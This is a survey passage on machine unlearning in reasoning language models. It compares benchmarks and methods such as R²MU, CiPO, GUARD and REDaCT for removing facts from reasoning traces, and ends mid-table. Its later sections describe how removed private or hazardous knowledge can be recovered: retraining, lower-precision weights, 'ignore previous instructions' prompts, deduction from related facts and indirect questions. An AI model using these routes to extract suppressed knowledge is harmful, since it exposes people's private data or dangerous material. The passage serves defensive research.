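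The same problem appears in models that read images. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) introduced RMLLMU-Bench, a benchmark with profiles of 500 invented people and 153 celebrities and 20,754 questions, half of which come with a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a trace for each question using only the profile and any picture. A smaller Gemini model checked that each step cited its evidence, added no outside knowledge and supported the answer, and sent failures back for another attempt. Human experts then reviewed the results.

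The benchmark looks for leaks in two ways. Software searches the trace for the exact forgotten detail, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the trace implies it. If the detail is that someone lives in Japan, a trace that places them in Tokyo passes the search but fails the judge. The leakage score is

0.5 × (share of traces with an exact match) + 0.5 × (share that the judge flags)

A trace that states the detail outright can count in both halves of the score, so paraphrased leaks get less weight. A second score measures whether the model can still reason by asking a judge three times whether each trace is valid and taking the majority verdict.

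With 5% of the data to forget, leakage through reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 82.4% before unlearning to 73.2% with gradient ascent and 74.3% with NPO. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it fell from 78.5% to 68.2% with gradient ascent and 69.8% with NPO. The paper rightly presents this leakage as severe, but the answers had hardly changed either. Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell only from 60.7% to 54.4% with gradient ascent and 55.6% with NPO. These figures are better evidence of weak unlearning overall than of a particular gap between the reasoning trace and the answer.

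One sample question asks for the hobby of an invented marine biologist called Alexis Thatcher. A model unlearned with MMUnlearner, a method made for image-reading models, still named her, her profession and her university in its trace, then declined to answer. A model unlearned with gradient ascent wrote a long string of repeating digits as its reasoning and left the answer blank. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses two further benchmarks of this kind, MLLMU-R and CLEAR-R.

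### Invented facts and model judges

Invented authors make a clean experiment, but they differ from the real people and methods that developers want models to forget. A real person's details may appear in thousands of pretraining documents, in many wordings and next to many related facts. *R-TOFU*'s model learned its invented authors in 10 passes through 4,000 fine-tuning examples. Models are also much worse at combining invented facts from fine-tuning than facts they learned naturally. *R-TOFU* may therefore understate how easily a model could reconstruct a real fact.

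The benchmark may also overstate leakage. GPT-4o was given the answers and told to write traces that reasoned as if it already knew them, so the model trained on those traces learned to state the answer repeatedly. Li, Fan and Zhuang found that the content of training traces affects leakage. When they trained their model on traces that said only "I recall this author", its traces never contained the distinctive phrase, although its answers always did. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic traces may not reflect real reasoning. They also tested only one model and didn't run formal privacy attacks, such as testing whether a given text was in the training data.

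Software can also fail to find the trace. When Li, Fan and Zhuang repeated their test on the R1-distilled Llama 8B, at least 60% of outputs lacked the closing think tag. Their software treated the whole of each such output as the answer, and reported that phrases appeared in 8% of traces and 100% of answers. If it had treated the whole output as the trace instead, it would have reported an equally large gap in the other direction from the same outputs.

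Model judges can err in a different way, because a judge that is shown the correct answer may see hints that nobody else would notice. Their scales also differ. A trace noting that Varno's first novel was *Saltmarsh* fails the test used by Wang and colleagues, because it contains relevant knowledge, but might score close to zero on R-TOFU's scale if the forgotten fact is the prize. *CiPO*, the later unlearning method by Li and colleagues, prompts its judge for a leakage score in almost the same words as *R-TOFU*. The similar wording makes results easier to compare, but any bias in the prompt will affect both.

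Grading traces from a model that was never trained on the forget set would show how often a judge mistakes guesses for learned knowledge. *R-TOFU* makes this easy because the distilled model can be graded before it is fine-tuned on the invented authors. If the judge gave its traces an average score of 0.20 at that stage, a score of 0.25 after unlearning would mean that very little knowledge was left.

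## Methods for removing knowledge from reasoning and answers

Training on the answer alone leaves most of a reasoning trace intact, so newer methods act on the trace too. The simplest apply the older losses to different parts of the output. Others disturb the model's internal activity while it processes a trace, or teach it to replace the old reasoning with new reasoning. One recent method corrects the output as the model produces it, without changing the weights.

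### Training on the trace, the answer or both

Yoon and colleagues tested three versions each of gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation on R-TOFU, their benchmark about invented authors. Every training example contains a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. The answer-only version computes the loss on the answer tokens, the trace-only version on the trace tokens, and the combined version on both. For the novelist Ilse Varno, trace-only training directly lowers the probability of "it won the Quillon Prize" in the trace, but not in the answer.

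They also tested three ways of teaching the model to reply "I don't know", or IDK. All three minimise

ℓ = ℓ_train(D_r) + ℓ_train(D_idk)

Both terms are ordinary training losses. D_r is the retain set, and D_idk contains the forget-set questions with new responses:

- Answer IDK replaces only the answer and leaves the trace out of the loss.
- Direct IDK replaces the trace with a flat statement of ignorance and the answer with another.
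- Reasoned IDK replaces the trace with a longer passage that takes up the question in the usual way, hesitates, and ends without an answer. For Varno it might read, "I need to work out which prize *Saltmarsh* won. There are several prizes for first novels, but I can't connect any of them to this book."

The table gives results for forget sets of 1% and 10% of the data. Utility measures how well the model still answers other questions, and higher is better in every column.

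| Training | Utility, 1% | Answer forgotten, 1% | Trace forgotten, 1% | Answer forgotten, 10% | Trace forgotten, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, answer only | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Gradient ascent, trace only | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent, both | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
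| Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Trace-only training had the best average of utility, answer forgetting and trace forgetting for all three gradient methods and all three sizes of forget set. With the smallest forget set, it removed more knowledge from the answers than answer-only training did. Yoon and colleagues explain that the model writes its reasoning first and has learned to reach the answer through it, so disrupting the reasoning also disrupts the answer.

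It is less clear why the combined version did worse, since it trains on everything the trace-only version does. The stopping rule may be part of the reason. Yoon and colleagues kept the last epoch at which utility was at least 0.6, and utility falls below that limit sooner when the loss damages the model faster.

Reasoned IDK had the best average of the IDK variants. Unlike Answer IDK, Direct IDK trains the trace, but only on a short refusal, so a model that starts a trace in its usual way ("Okay, I need to figure out...") has no training example of how to continue without the fact. Reasoned IDK provides examples that run from that usual opening to an admission of ignorance. Yoon and colleagues say that the inconclusive reasoning blocks paths back to the forgotten answer and keeps the output well formed, which is plausible, but no experiment isolates this effect. The advantage shrinks with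 larger forget sets. At 5%, Reasoned IDK's average was 0.476 against 0.474 for Answer IDK, and at 10% trace-only gradient ascent did better than either.

Both approaches look weaker under a stricter test. *REDaCT* reran them and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each answer still contained the forgotten fact in any wording. After trace-only gradient ascent, 62.5% of answers still contained the fact with the 1% forget set and 81% with the 10% set. For Reasoned IDK, the figures were 32.5% and 83.5%. Coherent refusals under Reasoned IDK work out at 50%, 4% and 7% of all forget-set questions for the three sizes of forget set.

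When gradient ascent did stop the model from giving the right fact, the model usually made one up. With the two larger forget sets, about 94% of its non-leaking answers were fabricated. *GUARD* tracked word probabilities during gradient ascent and found a matching pattern. As the protected words became less likely, other names and facts became more likely, while words of refusal gained hardly any probability.

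### R²MU and the model's internal activity

Wang and colleagues introduced R²MU, which extends RMU. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on forget-set text, and R²MU also does this on reasoning traces.

The researchers first need traces to train on. They cut each forget-set text into N pieces of equal length, add an opening think tag to each piece, and let the model write a trace r_i. The new loss applies RMU's target to those traces:

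ℓ_unthink = average over D_f of (1/N) · Σ_i ‖M_θ(r_i) − c·u‖²

The other symbols have the same meanings as in RMU's loss. On its own, this loss could teach the model that reasoning in general should produce noise, so a third term protects reasoning on other subjects:

ℓ_CoT = average over D_CoT of ‖M_θ(r) − M_θ₀(r)‖²

D_CoT is LIMO, a set of mathematics problems with traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This term keeps the activity on mathematical traces close to its original value. The full objective is

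ℓ = ℓ_RMU + α · ℓ_unthink + β · ℓ_CoT

where ℓ_RMU already contains RMU's own forget and retain losses. The table shows results on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, with the same scoring of traces and the same three reasoning tests as in the earlier experiments with RMU. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Leaking traces | Correct answers on WMDP | Average reasoning score | MMLU |
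|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| R²MU without ℓ_CoT | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU without ℓ_CoT | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
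| R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

Leaks in the traces almost disappeared, and the models kept nearly all their reasoning ability. Without the third term, the Llama model failed every reasoning problem, but its MMLU score was almost the same as with the full method. Testing only general knowledge would therefore have missed the damage.

The method is sensitive to the balance between the terms. The Llama model scored 40.0% on MATH-500 with the term for reasoning at a quarter of its chosen weight, compared with 84.2% at full weight. Raising α too far also caused a sharp drop. Wang and colleagues list this tuning, which a developer may have to repeat for each application, as a limitation of the method.

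They also used R²MU to make models safer, taking the forget set from the STAR-1 safety examples. On three sets of harmful requests, the average share of safe responses rose from 51.7% to 84.0% for the Llama model and from 60.1% to 85.8% for the Qwen model. With RMU, the averages were 63.6% and 69.8%.

The scoring of the WMDP traces does not distinguish a model that reasons fluently without the dangerous facts from one that fills its trace with punctuation, because both would pass.

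### Reasoning collapse

In October 2026, *REDaCT* reported that R²MU had the second kind of result on R-TOFU. After R²MU, the R1-distilled Llama 8B gave no forgotten facts in its answers, but its reasoning collapsed (the trace turned incoherent or repetitive, or never ended) on 95% of prompts from the 1% forget set, 100% from the 5% set and 99.3% from the 10% set. When asked which award an invented author had won, the model wrote one full stop after another, never closed its trace and gave no answer. Its utility on other questions fell from 0.787 to between 0.55 and 0.59.

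*GUARD* ran R²MU separately, with different training settings, and used software to check the form of the outputs. An output failed if it had no closing think tag, a trace of fewer than 20 tokens, almost no answer, heavy repetition or many malformed characters. The failure rate was 95% for 40 outputs on R-TOFU and 88% for 230 outputs in a test with STAR-1, a data set on which Wang and colleagues had reported good results.

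These findings don't refute the WMDP results, because the two benchmarks differ in a way that probably matters. WMDP's forget set consists of biology articles, which are very different from the mathematics that R²MU protects. In R-TOFU, the model must forget some invented authors and remember others, and the traces about both groups open with the same phrases and follow the same pattern. Pushing the activity behind "Okay, I need to figure out which award..." towards noise may damage how the model starts any such trace, and mathematical examples would do little to protect it. *REDaCT* also used the settings that Wang and colleagues had found best for their own tests, and nobody knows how much retuning them for R-TOFU would have helped.

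Another complication is that *REDaCT*'s Llama experiments start from a model that was damaged before any unlearning. Li and colleagues tested this model, the fine-tuned one that accompanies R-TOFU. It scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 23.6% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The distilled model it came from had scored 61.6% and 53.2%. The damage can't easily explain the whole result, because R²MU also collapsed on 90.7% of non-leaking responses from a separate Qwen model. But the researchers trained that model with the same recipe, so it may have had some of the same weakness.

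Li and colleagues trained their own target model, for longer but at the same learning rate, and it kept its score on GSM8K. On this model, R²MU lowered GSM8K accuracy from 61.7% to between 49% and 57%, and the scores for forgetting were only moderate, at 0.41 to 0.51 for answers and 0.45 to 0.57 for traces. Gibberish scores above 0.9 on the same scale, so most of these outputs can't have collapsed. But when Li and colleagues applied R²MU to a newer Qwen3 model, the model stopped producing reasoning altogether. R²MU's outcome seems to depend heavily on the model, the data and the settings, so a developer would have to read the model's outputs before trusting the scores.

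Reading the outputs is necessary because the usual scores can favor collapsed output. R-TOFU's step-by-step measures give a new trace a higher score when it differs from the original. In the award example, REDaCT's own method kept the first two sentences of the original trace, which only restate the question, and then declined to answer. R²MU produced a string of full stops. On the measure of difference in meaning, the refusal scored 0.35 and the full stops scored 0.88. With the 10% forget set, the collapsed trace scored better than the coherent refusal on both step-by-step measures for 385 of 400 questions.

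R-TOFU's answer scores have a similar problem. A polite refusal repeats the author's name and other words from the question, so it overlaps with the correct answer. For four of the 400 questions, the correct answer is that nobody knows, so a proper refusal counts as remembering.

### Counterfactual reasoning with CiPO

Methods that only suppress text do not specify what the model should write instead. CiPO (counterfactual unlearning through iterative preference optimization), which Li and colleagues proposed in April 2026, trains the model to give a different answer and a seemingly sound argument for it. The goal is an output the model might have written if it had never seen the forget set.

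CiPO works in four steps. For the question about Varno's prize, they would go like this:

1. The model that is about to unlearn writes a false answer, such as "the Tavish Award".
2. The same model works backwards from that answer and writes a trace that leads to it without using the forgotten fact.
3. A short warm-up trains the model to imitate these counterfactual traces and answers.
4. In each later round, the current model answers the forget-set questions again. Training then makes the counterfactual output more probable and the output it has just written less probable.

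The model writes its own counterfactuals because they match its style, whereas training on another model's text would also shift it towards that model's habits. The fourth step matters because the way the model leaks knowledge changes during training, so bad examples collected before training would soon be out of date.

For the preference step, Li and colleagues use SimPO, an existing loss. In its standard form, with z⁺ for the preferred trace and answer and z⁻ for the rejected ones,

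ℓ_SimPO = −log σ( (b/|z⁺|) · log p(z⁺ | x) − (b/|z⁻|) · log p(z⁻ | x) − m )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, |z| is the length in tokens, b is a scale and m is a margin. Dividing by length keeps a long trace from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. Suppose b is 2, m is 0.5, and the average log probability per token is −0.5 for the counterfactual and −0.3 for the leaking output. The loss is then about 1.24. If training moves these averages to −0.3 and −1.5, the loss falls to 0.14. Unlike NPO, SimPO doesn't compare the model with a copy from before training, which suits unlearning because that copy still contains the fact to be forgotten.

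The whole objective in round t is

ℓ_t = [t > T] · ℓ_SimPO + λ₁ · ℓ_imitate + λ₂ · ℓ_r

The bracket equals 0 during the T warm-up rounds and 1 afterwards. ℓ_imitate is the ordinary training loss on the counterfactuals, and ℓ_r is the retain loss. When Li and colleagues stopped after the warm-up, the model had forgotten almost nothing. Removing SimPO weakened forgetting more than removing any other part, and replacing the fresh samples with fixed ones also made forgetting much weaker.

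On R-TOFU, CiPO scored between 0.52 and 0.55 for forgotten answers and between 0.45 and 0.61 for forgotten traces, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 before unlearning. It kept more utility than R²MU with every forget set, and GSM8K accuracy stayed between 56% and 61%. With the largest forget set, R²MU removed more from the traces, scoring 0.57 compared with CiPO's 0.45. CiPO probably removed more than these scores indicate, because a false answer such as "Varno won the Tavish Award" shares most of its words with the correct one.

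The comparison with older methods is less reliable. With the smallest forget set, gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and all three IDK variants scored zero on GSM8K and 23% to 24% on MMLU, almost exactly the same as the damaged R-TOFU model. In *GUARD*'s experiments, gradient ascent and three similar methods left average scores of 38% to 45% on harder reasoning tests, down from 48%. These methods therefore don't have to destroy reasoning, and something in the shared training code or settings may explain part of CiPO's lead.

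A second test used knowledge the model had learned naturally. Li and colleagues collected 260 questions that the R1-distilled Llama 8B could already answer about private details of public figures, and tried to make it forget the answers to half of them.

| Method | Forgotten questions still answered correctly | Trace leak score | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
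| Answer IDK | 5.4% | 0.64 | 10.4% |
| Reasoned IDK | 55.0% | 0.53 | 49.6% |
| R²MU | 34.9% | 0.45 | 70.4% |
| CiPO | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |

CiPO did the least damage to what the model was meant to keep. Answer IDK removed more of the targeted knowledge, but the model also stopped answering nearly all the other questions. After CiPO, the model still correctly answered about a third of the questions it was meant to forget, so the abstract's claim that CiPO completely removes the knowledge is too strong.

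Li and colleagues argue that refusals have a drawback, because a model that declines only certain questions reveals which data its developer removed. That concern is real, but teaching a model to give false, or counterfactual, answers instead is an odd way to protect someone. A false address or medical history attached to a real name can also cause harm, and the person who asked for deletion may prefer a refusal. The case for counterfactual answers is stronger for copyrighted or hazardous material, where a wrong answer defames nobody, although a wrong laboratory procedure could be dangerous.

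### Rewritten refusals with GUARD

*GUARD*, from September 2026, also specifies what the model should write, but its replacement ends in a refusal. It resembles Reasoned IDK. The main differences are that the replacement starts from the model's own trace and that the developer trains the model in two stages.

The model first answers each forget-set question normally. GPT-5.4 mini then rewrites the trace and answer, keeping the tone and public context but removing the protected facts, so that the trace moves naturally to uncertainty and the model declines to answer. In a check of 400 rewritten examples, 93% were clean, 15 still leaked protected facts and 16 contained unsupported claims.

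The second step leaves the model's weights frozen and learns a short sequence of guidance tokens, which go at the end of the prompt. These are vectors of numbers with no corresponding words, and training adjusts them until the model writes the new responses. The forget loss is

ℓ_f = ½ · (average loss on the trace) + ½ · (average loss on the closing tag and answer)

If a trace had 300 tokens and the answer had 30, an ordinary average over tokens would give the answer only 9% of the weight. Weighting the two equally makes the model learn the refusal as thoroughly as the reasoning before it. A retain loss keeps the guided model's predictions on other questions close to the original ones.

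Finally, training copies the guided behaviour into the model so that it needs no special prompt. The model with guidance tokens acts as the teacher, and the same model without them learns to match the teacher's predictions through a small set of added weights. With the smallest forget set, the three steps took about half an hour on one GPU.

On the Llama model with the 5% forget set, GUARD scored 0.84 for forgetting answers and 0.62 for forgetting traces, while utility fell from 0.73 to 0.71. R²MU scored higher on forgetting, at 0.96 and 0.93, but nearly all its outputs had collapsed. The average score on mathematics, logic and science tests fell from 48% before unlearning to 47% after GUARD and 39% after R²MU. Rewording the questions, adding pressure to answer, or spreading the attempt to get an answer over three turns lowered GUARD's score for forgetting answers only slightly, to between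 0.78 and 0.80.

*GUARD* also proposes the Natural Forgetting Response Score (NFRS), which measures how natural a model's responses look after unlearning. Scores run from 0 to 1. Outputs that fail the software check described above get zero, and a language model grades the rest for fluent reasoning and no invented facts. GUARD scored 0.85 and R²MU scored 0.02 with the 5% forget set.

NFRS is useful for detecting a collapse, but a high score is not evidence of forgetting, because the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.97. The measure also favours the kind of response that GUARD trains, since CiPO's deliberate substitutes would count as inventions. The main judge was GPT-5.4 mini, which had also rewritten the training examples, though two other judges gave similar grades.

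*GUARD* found that both the answer and the trace needed training. According to its text, supervising only the answer gave 0.79 for forgotten answers and 0.14 for traces, while supervising only the trace gave 0.36 and 0.60. (The table's labels are the other way round, but the text's version makes more sense.) In the best result for gradient ascent, by contrast, training on the trace alone also did the most to remove the answer. The difference is reasonable because breaking a trace can make the answer fail by accident, but a model has to learn to refuse coherently.

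The same procedure raised the average share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45% to 96% on the Llama model. *GUARD* recommends also checking for needless refusals, which tests on harmful requests can't reveal. It criticizes STaR, another method from 2026 that regulates sensitive traces, for disrupting the old reasoning without building a replacement, the same criticism it makes of R²MU.

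### Correcting the trace during generation

*REDaCT* describes a method of the same name that adds a small detector and a learned correction to the software that runs the model. The model itself is unchanged, so its weights still contain the knowledge, but the method is meant to stop that knowledge from reaching the reader.

1. The model writes a full trace and answer as usual.
2. The leak detector reads the trace one sentence at a time and marks each sentence as leaking or clean.
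3. The software cuts the trace just before the first leaking sentence and discards everything after that point.
4. It adds the corrective embedding, a learned sequence of 16 vectors, to the end of what remains.
5. The model continues from there and writes a new trace and answer.
6. The detector checks again, up to three times in all, and then checks the answer in the same way.

Suppose a trace begins, "Let me think about which prize *Saltmarsh* won. I recall that it was the Quillon Prize." The software keeps the first sentence, adds the corrective embedding, and lets the model continue. The model ends its trace and answers that it doesn't know which prize the novel won.

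The detector is a classifier with 125 million parameters, while the model it monitors has 8 billion. Its input is the question, the current sentence and up to two earlier sentences, which help it resolve pronouns such as "she". Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the training sentences using a list of facts about each author. The training data also included refusals labelled as clean, so that the detector wouldn't flag REDaCT's own replies and trigger another correction.

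Three terms train the corrective embedding:

ℓ = L_idk + max(0, 5 − L_forget) + max(0, L_retain − 1)

Each L is the loss on a possible continuation after the embedding, and a low loss means the model assigns that continuation a high probability. L_idk is the loss on a refusal, so the first term makes refusing more likely. L_forget is the loss on the original leaking text. The second term raises L_forget until it reaches 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% per token if the loss is averaged over tokens. Without that limit, training could keep raising L_forget indefinitely, as gradient ascent does.

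L_retain is the loss on reasoning about an unrelated author. The third term helps the model stay coherent by keeping ordinary reasoning text from becoming too unlikely, but it gives no further reward once the loss falls to 1. When the researchers set this limit to 0, the model more often wrote irrelevant facts from other authors' biographies, and when they set it to 3 or above, the model collapsed more often.

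REDaCT's results on R-TOFU are close to perfect. The table shows the results for the 10% forget set, and its last three columns break down the answers that didn't leak.

| Method | Answers without the fact | Utility | Invented facts | Coherent refusals | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, trace only | 19.0% | 0.77 | 94.7% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Reasoned IDK | 16.5% | 0.66 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 18.2% |
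| R²MU | 100% | 0.55 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| REDaCT | 100% | 0.79 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

REDaCT scored 0.98 out of 1 for forgotten traces here. It increased response time by 5.9% on forget-set questions, where the second attempt is only a short refusal, and by 0.8% on other questions. On the Qwen model, it again removed every forgotten fact from the answers, and 99.3% of the responses were coherent refusals.

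These tests were easy for REDaCT in one respect, because the main evaluation reused training questions. The researchers had trained the corrective embedding on traces from every forget-set question and the detector on many of the same questions. Their second test is better evidence because it used newly worded questions about the same authors, each written by Claude to combine about three related facts. No answer leaked. With the 1% forget set, the score for traces fell from 1.00 to 0.92 and 7.1% of responses collapsed, but with the larger sets the results hardly changed.

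A leak spread across several sentences would be harder to catch. For example, a trace could narrow down Varno's birthplace over four sentences that are each harmless alone. The detector also works only on complete traces, so a service that normally shows reasoning as it appears would have to delay it to avoid revealing the fact before REDaCT could remove it.

The larger limitation is that REDaCT leaves the knowledge in the weights. *REDaCT* calls the method a mitigation, not deletion. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the detector and recover every fact. That may be acceptable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and needs to stop a leak quickly, but it makes the method useless for an open model. The method is also an awkward response to an erasure request, because the company still holds the data in the model and needs a record of the protected facts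 to train the detector.

### Comparing the methods

No study has tested CiPO, GUARD and REDaCT against one another. Each row below compares two methods from a single study, scored the same way and applied to the R1-distilled Llama 8B. The first row uses WMDP. The others use R-TOFU with 5% of the data marked for forgetting, and in those rows a score of 1 means complete forgetting.

| Methods compared | Answer forgetting | Trace forgetting | Retained reasoning | Do the weights change? |
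|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²MU / RMU | 30.9% / 30.7% still answered correctly | 1.0% / 19.7% of traces leak | 52.6% / 49.5% on reasoning tests | Yes / yes |
| Reasoned IDK / trace-only gradient ascent | 0.50 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.35 | No reasoning test | Yes / yes |
| CiPO / R²MU | 0.52 / 0.41 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 60.7% / 57.5% on GSM8K | Yes / yes |
| GUARD / R²MU | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.93 | 47% / 39% on reasoning tests | Yes / yes |
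| REDaCT / R²MU | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0% / 100% of forget-set traces collapse | No / yes |

Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable. R²MU's score for trace forgetting is 0.45 in one study, 0.93 in another and 1.00 in a third, even though all three used the same benchmark and forget set size, because the studies used different target models, training settings or judges. CiPO's 0.61 might therefore be a better or worse result than GUARD's 0.62. Comparing the two methods would require running both on the same healthy target model, grading the traces with the same judge, and counting collapsed outputs as failures.

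## Whether removed knowledge can be worked out again

A high forgetting score means that the model didn't give a fact when asked, either in its answer or in its trace. The score doesn't show what happened to the fact inside the model. The fact may be suppressed, meaning the weights still hold it but the model has been trained not to produce it. It may be gone from the weights but deducible from other facts that the model kept. Or it may be absent, neither stored nor deducible.

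Direct questions can't distinguish these cases, which carry different risks. Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to restore a suppressed fact. A capable person or model can work out a deducible fact from other facts, without any retraining. An absent fact has to come from outside the model, for example from a search tool.

### Training the knowledge back

Researchers test for suppression by training an unlearned model a little further and seeing what returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out the logic. Some of the forgotten facts serve as targets, and the extra training data contains none of them. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data shouldn't learn the targets from such material. If the unlearned model recovers them, it probably had them already. The useful measure is therefore a difference:

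hidden knowledge = recovery in the unlearned model − recovery in the retrained model

Suppose the unlearned model answers 60% of the target questions after the extra training and the retrained model answers 5%. Then the 55-point difference came from knowledge left in the weights, and the other 5 points could be guesses.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) trained unlearned models on one part of the forget set and tested them on a separate part. On both datasets, the models produced the missing keyword more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been shallow. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) ran a similar test on a 3-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama model. Training on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts substantially restored the others, and in most of the models even harmless training data brought some knowledge back. Unlearning had mainly strengthened influences inside the network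 that worked against the right answer, as one would expect if it had hidden the facts.

The extra data can undo unlearning even if it isn't about the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (2025) compared text loosely related to a forgotten person, facts about car brands, and placeholder text. Every kind of harmless data in the benchmark undid some of the unlearning, and data closer to the forgotten material undid more. Placeholder text can't teach a model a biography, so any knowledge that returned after training on it must already have been in the weights.

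A model can resist other kinds of attack and still regain removed knowledge through further training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut the Yi-6B model's score on the forgotten task from 78.90 to 0.00. Special prompts, jailbreaks, examples in the context and lower-precision weights all failed to restore the score, but further training raised it to 78.21. *DUET* (2026) trained a refusal into a model's weights by having it imitate a copy that had instructions in its prompt. When users told the models to ignore previous instructions, the score for forgotten answers rose from 4.52 to 37.62 in the prompted copy but only from 5.98 to 7.27 in the trained model. This is good evidence that a prompt can't easily undo the trained refusal, but it doesn't show whether retraining could.

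Storing the weights at lower precision, which can round away the small changes that unlearning made, did recover removed knowledge in other models. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it brought back 85.7% of the answers that an instruction-tuned Llama model had stopped giving after gradient ascent. It brought back only 4.0% after PALU, a method that acts on the first few tokens of a response. A failed recovery attempt therefore shows only that one kind of attack didn't work on one model.

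Newer methods still have this weakness. *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own method and a recent competing one became less effective after one pass of training on the forget set. This test is less conclusive than the others because the training data contained the answers, so the model could have learned some of them from scratch.

### Copying a model that never knew

Many unlearning methods aim for outputs like those of a model that never saw the forgotten data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching those outputs is enough to remove the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models agreed almost perfectly.

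When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The result was similar when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave alike while one keeps an ability the other never had.

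The experiment used models with only 100 million parameters, and forgetting a language is much broader than forgetting a fact. Its result still weakens the evidence for any method that researchers judge by its outputs, such as CiPO's counterfactual answers or GUARD's refusals. In reasoning models, some unlearned answers came back when evaluators shortened the trace, which is another sign of suppression.

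### Facts that follow from other facts

Removing a fact completely may not be enough if the model still knows other facts that imply it. Suppose that a model knows three things about a family:

- Ann is Bea's mother.
- Bea is Carl's mother.
- Ann is Carl's grandmother.

If a developer deletes the third fact, anyone who knows that a mother's mother is a grandmother can still work it out from the first two.

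Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe this with the deductive closure of a set of facts. For facts K and rules R, the closure Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing new. Deleting a set of facts U achieves deep unlearning of a target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains after the deletion. In the family, deleting only the grandmother fact fails this test. Deleting "Bea is Carl's mother" as well passes it.

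The number of deletions needed can depend on which second fact the developer removes. Suppose the model also knows that Ann is Dan's mother and that Dan is Bea's full brother. Deleting "Ann is Bea's mother" is no longer enough, because those two facts imply it. The developer would have to remove one of them too, for three deletions in total. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if leaving out any part of it would make the target deducible again. One target can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

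They score an unlearning method by comparing the facts it removed, U, with the minimal set U* that it came closest to removing:

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of all facts outside U* that the model kept. A method that removes only "Ann is Carl's grandmother" gets a recall of 0.5, although anyone who can reason could still deduce that fact from the ones that remain. Even a recall of 0.8 can leave the target deducible.

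To test this at a larger scale, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules of kinship, and taught the facts to four language models. They then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single relationship could require removing more than 10 facts. Among the four methods they tested, the best average accuracy with recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so even the best method removed nearly a quarter of the other facts along with the target. The models lost more of the other family relationships than of the jobs and birthplaces.

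Family trees follow unusually many strict rules, so these numbers probably overstate the problem for most facts. Real knowledge also contains many weaker clues. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) unlearned 200 real facts from each of two instruction-tuned models, then collected the related facts that each model retained. A stronger model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well the target fact could be inferred from those related facts alone.

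In most of the tests, the measured success of unlearning fell by at least 20% when the measure took related facts into account. One method's score on a Llama model dropped from 0.96 to 0.66. In one case, the model had apparently unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, but it still linked the firm to a property company and identified that company as the building's owner. These links make the unlearned fact a good guess but don't prove it, since companies own many buildings that their best-known architects didn't design. Still, if the information is private, a good guess may do as much harm as proof.

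### Asking in a roundabout way

Qian and colleagues tested whether indirect questions could get around unlearning. If a model has forgotten that somebody was a French citizen, for example, they might ask on which continent the person held citizenship. They used six logical forms of question on three models: an instruction-tuned Llama and two sizes of Qwen3. Their score for forgetting is

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

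The table shows this score as a percentage for three methods on the Llama model. The task-vector method takes the change in weights that learning the facts would cause and subtracts it from the model's weights.

| Form of question | Task vector | NPO | PALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59.0 | 71.9 | 21.0 |
| Chain of two facts | 63.5 | 60.6 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 27.6 | 26.8 | 14.6 |
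| Eliminating the alternatives | 34.9 | 31.4 | 78.6 |

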